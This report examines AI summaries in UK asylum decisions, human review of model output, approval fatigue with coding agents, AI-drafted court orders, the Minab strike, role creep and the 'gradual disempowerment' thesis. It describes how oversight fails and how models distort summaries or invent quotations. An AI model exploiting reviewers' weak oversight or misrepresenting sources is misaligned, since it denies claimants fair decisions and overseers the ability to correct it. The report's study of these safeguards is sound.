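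The lawyers also doubt that caseworkers can consider everything and still save time, because they would have to check each summary against the whole transcript. They suspect that caseworkers rely on the summaries to a material extent.

That inference is plausible, but the pilot figures do not prove it. Summaries saved caseworkers 23 minutes, or 32 per cent of the time spent on transcripts, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Caseworkers were clearly still reading more than the summary. They may have skipped a third of the transcript, or read all of it faster because they already knew the outline. Several described the summary as a refresher, which fits the second explanation. The Home Office could find out by recording which pages caseworkers open and for how long.

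The opinion is also weaker where it treats the quality check as a comparison of how many claims each group granted or refused. The Home Office's wording suggests that reviewers judged whether each decision was sound. That is a better test, but the lawyers are right that it did not measure whether the summaries had captured the material facts.

They do not object to every summary. A judge managing a case with years of correspondence might find one invaluable, they write, because the parties can point out at a hearing what it has missed. Asylum claimants cannot do this, because the Home Office does not tell them about the summary or show it to them. Its reason is that the summary is only an extra aid and the caseworker must still review the full transcript.

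The legal opinion was written for a campaign group and has no legal force, and no court appears to have ruled on its argument. The official replies have mostly restated the ministry's position. In an earlier answer, also titled *Asylum*, Norris (2026) responded to an April 2026 question about error rates with the figures from the 2024 pilots. In October, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, and that the department would publish updated evaluations. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) also reports that the independent inspector of borders and immigration was considering an inspection.

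Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, reports that spot checks of summaries in live use found a higher error rate than the pilot had. Experts checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed, or 22 per cent. If the checkers chose those summaries at random, the true rate is probably between 17 and 28 per cent. The Home Office has not published the form the checkers used, so a failure could be anything from a misspelt village name to a missing account of torture. In the pilot, specialists would have removed the failed summaries before anyone used them, but they check too few in live use to do that.

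Alsherif and Deen write that caseworkers do not have to verify a tool's output against the source, while the minister, Norris, states that they must read all the evidence. Both statements can be true. A caseworker who reads the transcript after the summary has met Norris's requirement, but may read it quickly and with the summary's version of the story already in mind.

### How a summary can change a decision

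Suppose a claimant says in an interview, "I think they arrested me in March, but I was ill and I'd lost track of the days." A hospital letter in the file puts the arrest in April. The most useful part of the answer is the claimant's doubt about the date. If the summary leaves it out and reads "The claimant was arrested in March", the caseworker sees a firm statement that contradicts the letter, and may conclude that the claimant is lying.

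A summary can also leave something out, such as a claimant's only mention, on page 31, that the police had already taken a brother. The lawyers cite research in which language models gave too much weight to the beginning or end of a long text and missed information in the middle. They also cite evidence that models handle implied meaning poorly, which matters when people describe things they find hard to say aloud.

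Even a summary that includes every important fact can favour one outcome. It may give four sentences to the journey to Britain and one to the beating that prompted it. It may open with an inconsistency about dates, so the caseworker reads the rest with suspicion. "The claimant alleges that officers beat him" and "Officers beat the claimant" report the same answer in different tones. A fact-checker comparing each sentence with the transcript might find no errors in any of these.

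Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often such changes happen. On average across the models they tested, 26 per cent of summaries had a different tone from the original, and about 10 per cent drew disproportionately on its beginning. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), explains the method. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted the mismatches. To test for emphasis, they divided each original into thirds and calculated how closely the summary resembled each third.

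Most of the changes in tone were small. In the earlier version, which used 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews, the most common shifts were between neutral and one of the other labels. No model turned more than about 2 per cent of the product reviews from negative to positive. Most of the models were small or old, so the rates may be a poor guide to current models.

The researchers then tested whether a change in tone affects readers. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or a model's summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, against 52 per cent for those who read the originals. The experiment shows that a distorted summary can change what people choose. But the researchers deliberately picked summaries with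 extreme changes in tone, such as from negative to positive, so the average effect of an ordinary summary must be much smaller.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, studied what happens when people read both the summary and the source, as asylum caseworkers are supposed to. They asked 278 Americans to rate four products on a five-point scale after reading a description, and to rate them again after reading an AI summary of customer reviews and after reading some of the reviews themselves. Some participants read the summary first and others read the reviews first. Half of the materials were positive and half negative. The researchers wrote the opposite version of each summary by hand, so the study tested readers, not a model's accuracy.

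A summary moved ratings in its own direction by about 0.9 points when people read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. Negative summaries had more effect than positive ones, especially when they came first. This pattern may not carry over to asylum claims, because judging whether someone was tortured is very different from shopping for a dog leash. If it does, a summary that makes an account look doubtful would hurt a claim more than a favourable one would help it.

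When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews. This supports the Home Office's insistence that caseworkers read the transcript, because a reader who sees the original can correct a false first impression. But the conflict between a negative summary and four glowing reviews is obvious. A summary that omits the brother's arrest does not openly contradict the transcript, so the caseworker will notice the arrest only by reading page 31 carefully.

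Participants also rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, and often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. The Home Office's evidence against over-reliance was that caseworkers did not feel influenced, which is weak evidence if caseworkers misjudge that influence as these shoppers did.

### Searching with a model

Asylum Policy Search changes how a caseworker looks for information as well as what they read. It gives one answer, where an ordinary search engine gives several pages to compare. This difference worried Shah and Bender. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of search in an experiment with 90 people. Each participant imagined running a delivery business and chose between two cars, five times. The better car had more cargo space for its length. Some participants used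 a search engine, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in prose without links.

People using the model took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for those using the search engine. They asked fewer but more complicated questions, and they enjoyed the task more. On the first four choices, the two groups were similarly accurate, with 95 per cent correct using the model and 92 per cent using the search engine.

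For the fifth choice, the researchers picked a car that the model often got wrong. When asked about the cargo space with the back seats folded down, the model tended to report the space with them up. Accuracy fell to 47 per cent among people using the model, compared with 93 per cent among those using the search engine. Afterwards, the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

The model misled only some people, because its answer depended on how they asked. Of the 51 people using it, 30 asked only once on the fifth choice. It gave 23 of them a wrong answer, and they all chose the wrong car. The other seven got a right answer and chose the right car. Most of those it misled had pasted in the whole question. All 11 people who asked four or more separate questions got correct figures and chose correctly. Nobody who received a wrong answer asked again about the same car. The participants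 made the choices themselves, but on this task their choices followed what the model had told them.

In a second experiment, with 120 people and an older model, GPT-3, the researchers tried marking doubtful figures. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces, and the tool highlighted a figure in red if its probability was 50 per cent or less. One group saw only the red highlights, another also saw the remaining figures highlighted in green, and a third saw plain text. The model usually made an error on the last of the three choices.

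With plain text, 26 per cent of people got the last choice right. Red highlights raised this to 53 per cent, and red and green together to 58 per cent. People who saw a red figure were more likely to ask a follow-up question, which took extra time. They asked far fewer follow-ups when the first answer was correct, so the highlights directed their effort roughly where it was needed.

Asking again was unusually likely to produce the correct answer in this experiment, because the researchers had given the model the correct figures for every question except the first one on the last choice. A caseworker who asks the same tool a second time may get the same mistake. Highlighting can't mark information that the model left out, and it depends on the model being unsure when it is wrong. A confident error would appear in green, which could make it more convincing.

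Both models are long out of date, and current search tools usually provide links. A newer model would probably not confuse the two measurements of cargo space. The results still show how people behave when a tool has been right four times and then makes a mistake.

### Making a summary safer to use

When an agency limits a model to retrieving and summarising, the official keeps formal authority over the decision. But the model gains effective authority over any fact the official knows only from its summary. How much it gains depends on how easily the official can check the source and whether anyone looks for what the model left out.

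The simplest improvement is to link each sentence in a summary to the passage it is based on. A caseworker could then check "arrested in March" in a few seconds and see the doubt in the original answer. The Home Office pilot's designers left references out to keep the system simple, and some users complained that this reduced the time they saved. Links would help caseworkers catch misstatements, invented facts and changes in tone, but not omissions, because nothing in the summary would link to the omitted passage.

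The lawyers suggest an index instead, which might list the paragraphs where the claimant describes torture. This would let the caseworker read the claimant's own words in context, including the hesitations. An index can also miss a paragraph, but it is less likely to make the caseworker feel they already know the story. It would probably save less time than a summary.

Caseworkers already have access to the transcript, and the results of Wang and colleagues suggest that they should read it first, then use the summary as a reminder while writing the decision. Caseworkers would then save less time. An agency could limit the extra reading by requiring this order only before a refusal, since a wrong refusal does a claimant far more harm than a wrong grant.

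Better instructions to the model may also help. In one method that Alessa and colleagues tested, the model summarises the beginning, middle and end of a text separately, giving each equal space so that the middle isn't left out. But none of their 18 methods worked for every model and task, and some made the output worse in other ways. An agency would have to test any such change on its own files.

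To check a summary for omissions, a reviewer should read the transcript first, list the facts that could affect the decision, and only then open the summary. A reviewer who starts with the summary and looks up each statement will find errors but miss omissions. The sample also has to be large, because even if reviewers find no serious omission in 300 randomly chosen summaries, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or about 620 cases in a backlog of 62,000.

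Claimants and their lawyers could do some of this checking, since they know what the claimant said and have a strong motive to look for what is missing. Illingworth points out that claimants may already correct the record of the interview but cannot see the summary of it. Sharing the summary would add delay, and some claimants would dispute its emphasis as well as its facts, but it would be the only check that covers every case.

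None of these checks would show whether summaries change decisions. To find out, the Home Office could give each of a few hundred closed files to two caseworkers, one with a summary and one without, and compare their decisions. It could include some summaries that failed its own checks, which nobody should use on a live claim, and count how many caseworkers notice the faults.

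## Does human approval catch a model's mistakes?

The Home Office relies on caseworkers to notice mistakes in a summary. Many other organisations have a similar safeguard, in which a person approves a model's output before it takes effect.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to check the model's work. A benefits official with two minutes for each refusal cannot read a 140-page file. The official also needs to know the rules well enough to see that the model has misapplied the walking test, and needs some information that does not come from the model, such as the hospital letter itself. Finally, the official must be able to reject the model's recommendation without being penalised for it. An official whose manager treats every disagreement as a delay will soon stop disagreeing. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) recommends that companies learn from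 overrides and near misses rather than treat them as inefficiency.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have causal power (they can change what happens), epistemic access (they know enough about the system and the situation), self-control (they can direct their own attention and actions) and fitting intentions (they want to do the job properly). Someone with plenty of time to read but no power to refuse therefore cannot oversee a system effectively.

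*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework from a research seminar, adds that the error has to be detectable. An official who compares a draft letter with the file can find a wrong date, but even the most careful comparison won't reveal that a doctor sent in another patient's results.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Laws often rely on reviewers being able to do all this. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world, including the proposal that became the EU's AI Act, whose Article 14 covers human oversight. Twenty of the documents restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, a rule that an agency can get around by having someone click a button. Fourteen stressed the discretion of the person using the system. Seven called for "meaningful" human involvement,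 but none defined the term precisely.

Green argues that these policies have two flaws. The first is that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode risk-scoring tools, but typically to detain people the tool would have released, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

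The second flaw is that a promise of human oversight makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence, so a score worth using must be good enough to change one. The promise also shifts blame from the system to the people who use it, who become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

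Green wants agencies to justify each system in writing before they adopt it, rather than remove the human reviewer. The agency would have to show that the use is not one that should be banned outright, that the system is trustworthy enough for the stakes, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgement. If people are to oversee the system, the agency would also have to test whether they can, first with lay people and then with the staff who will do the job. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does for surveillance technology. Green would accept mainly or wholly automated decisions where little discretion is needed and the system is reliable.

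One reply to Green is that his evidence comes from badly arranged oversight. If *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* is right about the four conditions for effective oversight, a reviewer without time or power was unlikely to succeed, and the remedy is to give reviewers what they lack. Green himself cites an exception from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate overrode many of a scoring tool's errors.

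The evidence is also limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on the subject is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. This equally weakens Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms and any claim that they can. Some of the overrides he counts as harmful may also reflect different priorities. For example, a judge who detains someone with a low risk score may have misjudged the risk, or may be less willing to accept it.

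Under his remedy, a council could approve a report as carelessly as an official approves a letter, and the vendor may replace the language model a few months after the council approves it. Despite these objections, his main demand still holds, that an agency that says its reviewers catch errors should be able to show how many they catch.

### Two errors in 200

Suppose a reviewer at the benefits agency has 90 seconds to check each of 200 model outputs a day, which adds up to five hours of reading. If two of the outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 198 and a reviewer who reads nothing would approve all 200, so their approval rates would differ by one percentage point.

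Psychologists have studied similar tasks for decades, mostly with images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in 100 did. One in 100 is also the error rate in the benefits example. A reviewer who also missed 30 per cent would let through about three of the ten errors in a five-day week. If the reviewer also queried 2 per cent of the correct outputs, about four queries a day would be needless, or roughly three-quarters of all queries.

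In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. Rarity had no clear effect on people's ability to tell a target from everything else (sensitivity, g = 0.13), but people wanted much more evidence before reporting one (criterion, g = −1.80). Professional screeners showed no reliable difference from novices.

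Some of this reluctance is rational. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, a reviewer who wants to do the least harm should query an output only when what they see is more likely to come from a wrong output than from a right one by a factor of at least

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a needless query / cost of a missed error)

Before a reviewer queries an output, the evidence should be more likely to appear if the output is wrong than if it is right, by a factor that depends on the error rate and the harms involved. If a missed error and a needless query do equal harm, that factor is 1 when half of the outputs are wrong and 99 when one in 100 is. In the second case, it returns to 1 if a missed error does 99 times as much harm as a needless query, which is plausible for a wrongly stopped benefit. But the claimant bears that harm, while a needless query takes the reviewer's time and annoys colleagues,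 so the reviewer will tend to want too much evidence.

Inattention is another explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. This fits Bainbridge's remark about the limits of keeping watch. The two explanations suggest different remedies, since shorter shifts should help a reviewer whose mind wanders but not one who has learned that queries are rarely worth making.

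These results are only a rough guide to how people review a model's output. Much of the early research on vigilance used signals that soon disappeared. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a radiologist's scans stay on the screen, and so does a draft letter. However, a wrong refusal can be harder to spot than a knife in a suitcase, because it can look exactly like a right one. Caruso and colleagues also found larger effects in smaller studies, which suggests that the published results may exaggerate them. But miss rates can be higher at work than in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites rates as high as 30 per cent for radiologists and 95 per cent for baggage screeners.

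Longer checks would help, but they can take more time than they save. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through a case in which a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so checking everything saves time only if the error rate is above 4.5 per cent. The paper tested this on an AI reviewer, not on people. In the benefits example, a 20-minute check of every output would take about 33 hours of work for each error present. The harm to a claimant from a wrong refusal may well outweigh that, but the agency would need about nine reviewers instead of one, and it probably adopted the model to save staff time.

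### Permission requests in coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents, which write and run code for them, face the problem of rare errors dozens of times a day. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the result as "approval fatigue". According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, users at that time approved 93 per cent of the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent and reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

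A high approval rate does not prove that people approve out of habit. If 97 per cent of the commands were safe, careful users would approve 97 per cent of them. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

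An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped only six that it missed. Requiring both approvals would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, and interrupted the user all day.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the testers doing poorly. The testers were also working in a test environment, where they had nothing to lose if a file was deleted. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the fastest to click. People protecting their own work would probably do better than 13.6 per cent, but they would have to do far better to match the automated check.

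The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work. A user may reject a plan that contains no error because they want something else. But the contrast suggests that people do use a veto when they have an opinion on the question and such questions are rare enough to be worth reading.

Checking finished work is hard even when errors are common. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each work on six programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal, and the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, they rated their confidence four or five out of five.

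Better displays may not make human approval more reliable. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not make them meaningfully more accurate.

### Two court orders that nobody checked

In July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an opinion that referred to parties, allegations and quotations unrelated to the case. An order by Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, contained made-up quotations attributed to earlier cases. Bloomberg Law (2025) reports that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft Wingate's opinion, and that a law school intern had used ChatGPT to research Neals's order. Both judges withdrew the documents after litigants pointed out the errors, according to the ABA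 Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

The judges told a Senate inquiry in letters that neither ruling had gone through the review their offices were supposed to complete before release. Neals called the release "human error" (Reuters, *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors*, 2025), and Wingate wrote that the court had published an early draft. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him (Legal Insurrection, *Judges Admit Staff Used AI in Error Filled Court Orders*, 2025). Neals has also changed how his office reviews rulings.

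If the letters are accurate, these cases are little evidence of how well a judge catches a model's mistakes, because the review never took place. They show how easily a document can be issued with a judge's authority before the judge has reviewed it. A fluent draft full of citations looks finished, so it may be easier to release by accident than rough notes. The second clerk should help, provided they look up the cited cases rather than assume the first clerk did.

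The litigants caught the errors because they knew the case, had a reason to read closely and had a recognised way to object. Asylum claimants never see the summary, so they cannot catch errors in it.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System is a military intelligence and command platform built by the software company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help and 13,000 within a month. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes.

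A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many people worked at once, and planners had prepared some targets over several years, so this average is not the time anyone spent on each target. But the pace meant that the first day depended heavily on earlier checks. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that planners had also added hundreds of new locations in the weeks before the attack, which left far more material to review.

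On the first morning, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media give a higher figure. By July, the US government had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings (Associated Press, 2026). They were still unpublished in late November. Most of what is known about the cause comes from unnamed officials.

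Accounts of the Minab school strike emphasise different causes. Sources quoted by KEYT, an American television station, said that outdated intelligence was at least partly responsible, because the military believed the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. They described failures at several levels going back years. The Decoder points to flaws in the military's databases and a missed note saying that the building was a school. Three people told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", staff had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, which appeared in the software used to develop targets (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased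 review also blamed staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Former officials similarly told O'Connor that AI systems across the war had largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up.

These explanations can all be true, but they describe different failures of review. If the database was wrong and the screen showed nothing else, even a careful officer would have approved the target, and having more officers read the same entry would not have helped. If the screen showed the warnings, someone had the information but lacked the time or the will to act on it. Software that works as programmed can contribute to either failure by producing targets faster than people can check them.

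Nobody outside the investigation can say what part a language model played, if any. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets, and that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*). Akram-Boshar (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* that the US government stated in a court case the same month that it had used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, to enable strikes on Iran. None of these accounts connects a model to the school or reveals who approved the target, what that person saw or how long they had.

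US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. This could help if the AI checks other sources, but an AI that rereads the same database would only repeat that database's errors. Targeting experts cited by The Decoder suggest comparing each target with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

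### Where review has worked

Reviewers do best when they have their own evidence. The dermatologists studied by Chanda and colleagues rarely gave up a right answer for one that the cited sources did not seem to support. The staff in Allegheny County probably succeeded for the same reason, since they could compare the score with the report of neglect.

Skill also made a difference in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, where beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when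 a task without a defect came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that one visible failure does not keep people alert for long.

Planting known errors can keep reviewers alert for longer. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared in one display in ten. They found more of the real targets when the researchers added displays with known targets and told them afterwards where the target was. Further experiments suggested that this worked because targets seemed more common, and that it helped mainly with targets resembling the planted ones. Other researchers had tried making people wait before answering, or showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at, but neither stopped people from missing rare targets.

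Many countries require airports to insert false images of weapons into baggage scans. A benefits agency could plant faulty drafts in the same way, as long as it removed them before any letter went out. It would have to include drafts with missing hospital letters as well as drafts with wrong dates, because practice at spotting one error may not help with the other. The agency would also learn what share of errors its reviewers catch, which is the evidence Green asks for. However, planted cases are not always the best use of money. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

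An agency could also use a filter to raise the share of errors in what the reviewer reads. Suppose the filter picks out 20 of the day's 200 outputs, and those 20 contain four-fifths of the errors. About 8 per cent of the outputs the reviewer reads would then be wrong, instead of 1 per cent, and the same five hours would allow 15 minutes for each output instead of 90 seconds. The other 180 would go out unread, with about two errors a week among them, so the agency would still need to check a random sample of them to see whether the filter was missing more than that.

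## How does a model's role grow from helper to decider?

If an agency uses a filter and sends out 180 of its 200 daily letters unread, the model that drafted those 180 has in effect decided the claims. The agency may have adopted the filter to improve its checks, without ever discussing whether it wanted a model to decide anything.

### Function creep and role creep

Legal scholars have long studied a similar process called function creep, in which a system built for one purpose comes to serve others. In 2003, for example, the European Union began storing asylum seekers' fingerprints in its Eurodac database so that governments could work out which country should handle a claim. A 2013 law let police search it too.

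*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) describes function creep as a change in a data system's proper activity that transforms the system without people quite noticing, which is why they can fairly contest it. Systems change all the time, often for good reasons. A change becomes a problem when it creates a different kind of system but looks like an extension of the old one, because nobody then holds the debate that a new system would have faced.

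In role creep, the purpose can stay the same while the model's role grows. The benefits agency still assesses disability claims, but the model does more of the assessing. Delegation can give the model just as large a role, but openly, so critics can ask the agency to defend it. We can tell the two apart by asking whether someone with the authority to approve the model's present role did so knowing what it was. A series of approvals may fail that test if each covered only the latest step. Even an open vote doesn't always end the argument. Europe's legislators voted on Eurodac, and critics still call the result function creep because governments had collected the fingerprints for another reason.

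### How small extensions add up

Role creep often begins after a model has seemed to work well. Suppose the agency's model makes a wrong recommendation once in 100 claims. An official who carefully checks the first 50 recommendations has a 61 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, and may reasonably decide to check only one in five from then on. Of the next 50, the official checks ten and has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, so the model's record is likely to look better even though its error rate hasn't changed.

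The workload then rises to use up the time saved. If the model cuts the work on a claim from two hours to one, a manager with a backlog will soon give each official twice as many claims, and the official loses the hour that could have gone into checking. The change also becomes hard to reverse, since returning to the old method would take twice the staff.

Vendors have their own reasons to expand a model's role. A company that sells a search tool can charge more if the tool also summarises and recommends. It can add these functions in an update, which may not get the review that a new purchase would. A vendor can also expand the role by changing a default setting, as Anthropic did when it replaced most of its coding agent's permission requests with an automated check.

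Officials may lose skills they no longer use, although the evidence for deskilling is mixed. An official who cannot assess a file without help has little choice but to accept the model's recommendation.

Finally, people tend to compare each extension with the previous arrangement. Suppose the agency accepts any change that raises the expected harm from wrong decisions by no more than a tenth. Eight changes at that limit would more than double the harm, though none looked large on its own. Eight changes that each cut the harm by a tenth would more than halve it. Creep can therefore leave claimants better off, but the agency won't know whether they are better or worse off unless it compares the latest arrangement with the first.

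### What programmers hand over

The best measurements of this process come from programming, where companies can record what people let an agent do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 past sessions let the agent work without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 did so in over 40 per cent.

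Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something looks wrong. That is plausible, because people who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more. But the interruption rate doesn't measure how many mistakes users missed. In Anthropic's later test with planted commands, testers refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands late in a session than early on. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

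The longest 0.1% of the agent's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was fairly steady and did not jump when Anthropic released new models, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Users were probably also giving the agent longer tasks or more freedom.

An earlier study, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), combined a survey of 132 engineers and researchers with 53 interviews. One engineer compared growing trust in AI to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes, then for the last part of familiar ones, and eventually for the daily commute, following whatever route it suggested. Usage records showed a similar trend. Over six months, Claude Code's longest run of actions without human input in a session roughly doubled on average, from about 10 to 21, while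 the number of human turns fell by a third.

Most of these employees still said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. They tended to hand over tasks that were unimportant or easy to check, and to make design decisions themselves. Staff at an AI company are unusual users, and the study predates the current models. The engineer who described the change had noticed it, at least in hindsight, but a caseworker whose software changes with each update may find such a change harder to notice.

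### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, competition will push companies and governments to use it. They will then need people less, and people will have less power to demand anything in return.

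The losses could also reinforce one another. A company that earns its money with few employees can spend some of it on influencing the law, and a government that taxes such companies depends less on its citizens' wages. No AI system has to disobey anyone or seize power for this to happen, and each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could permanently lose control over society as a result. In the benefits agency, officials can refuse to apply a cruel rule or tell a journalist about it, but a ministry that uses a model to decide every claim no longer needs their cooperation.

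The main objection is that people would still have votes and property, and could use AI to defend their interests. If AI systems reliably did what people wanted, people could tell them to warn of a loss of control and help prevent it. Control could then be lost permanently only if the systems disobeyed, which is a different and more familiar worry.

Supporters can reply that even if each AI serves its own company faithfully, the companies together may produce a result that nobody wants, as happens with pollution. This reply has some merit but is not conclusive, because AI might also help people negotiate and enforce agreements. The argument also rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. Evidence that governments become less responsive to citizens as AI does more of their work would strengthen it.

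### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah has put its steps towards letting AI renew prescriptions in writing, which makes them easier to judge. State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024 the legislature created an office that can adjust how a rule applies to one AI product "for a limited, supervised period", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In October 2025, the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the programme in January in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), and described it as the first state-approved programme to let an AI "legally participate in medical decision-making" for renewals.

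Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The patient proves their identity and photographs the bottle or label, and the system looks up the prescription in a national database. A chatbot then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent changes in health and how well the drug is working. It either approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. The system covers about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, asthma and depression, but no controlled substances. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point.

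Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed even though it is titled a draft, sets out three phases of review.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| First | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Second | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Third | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

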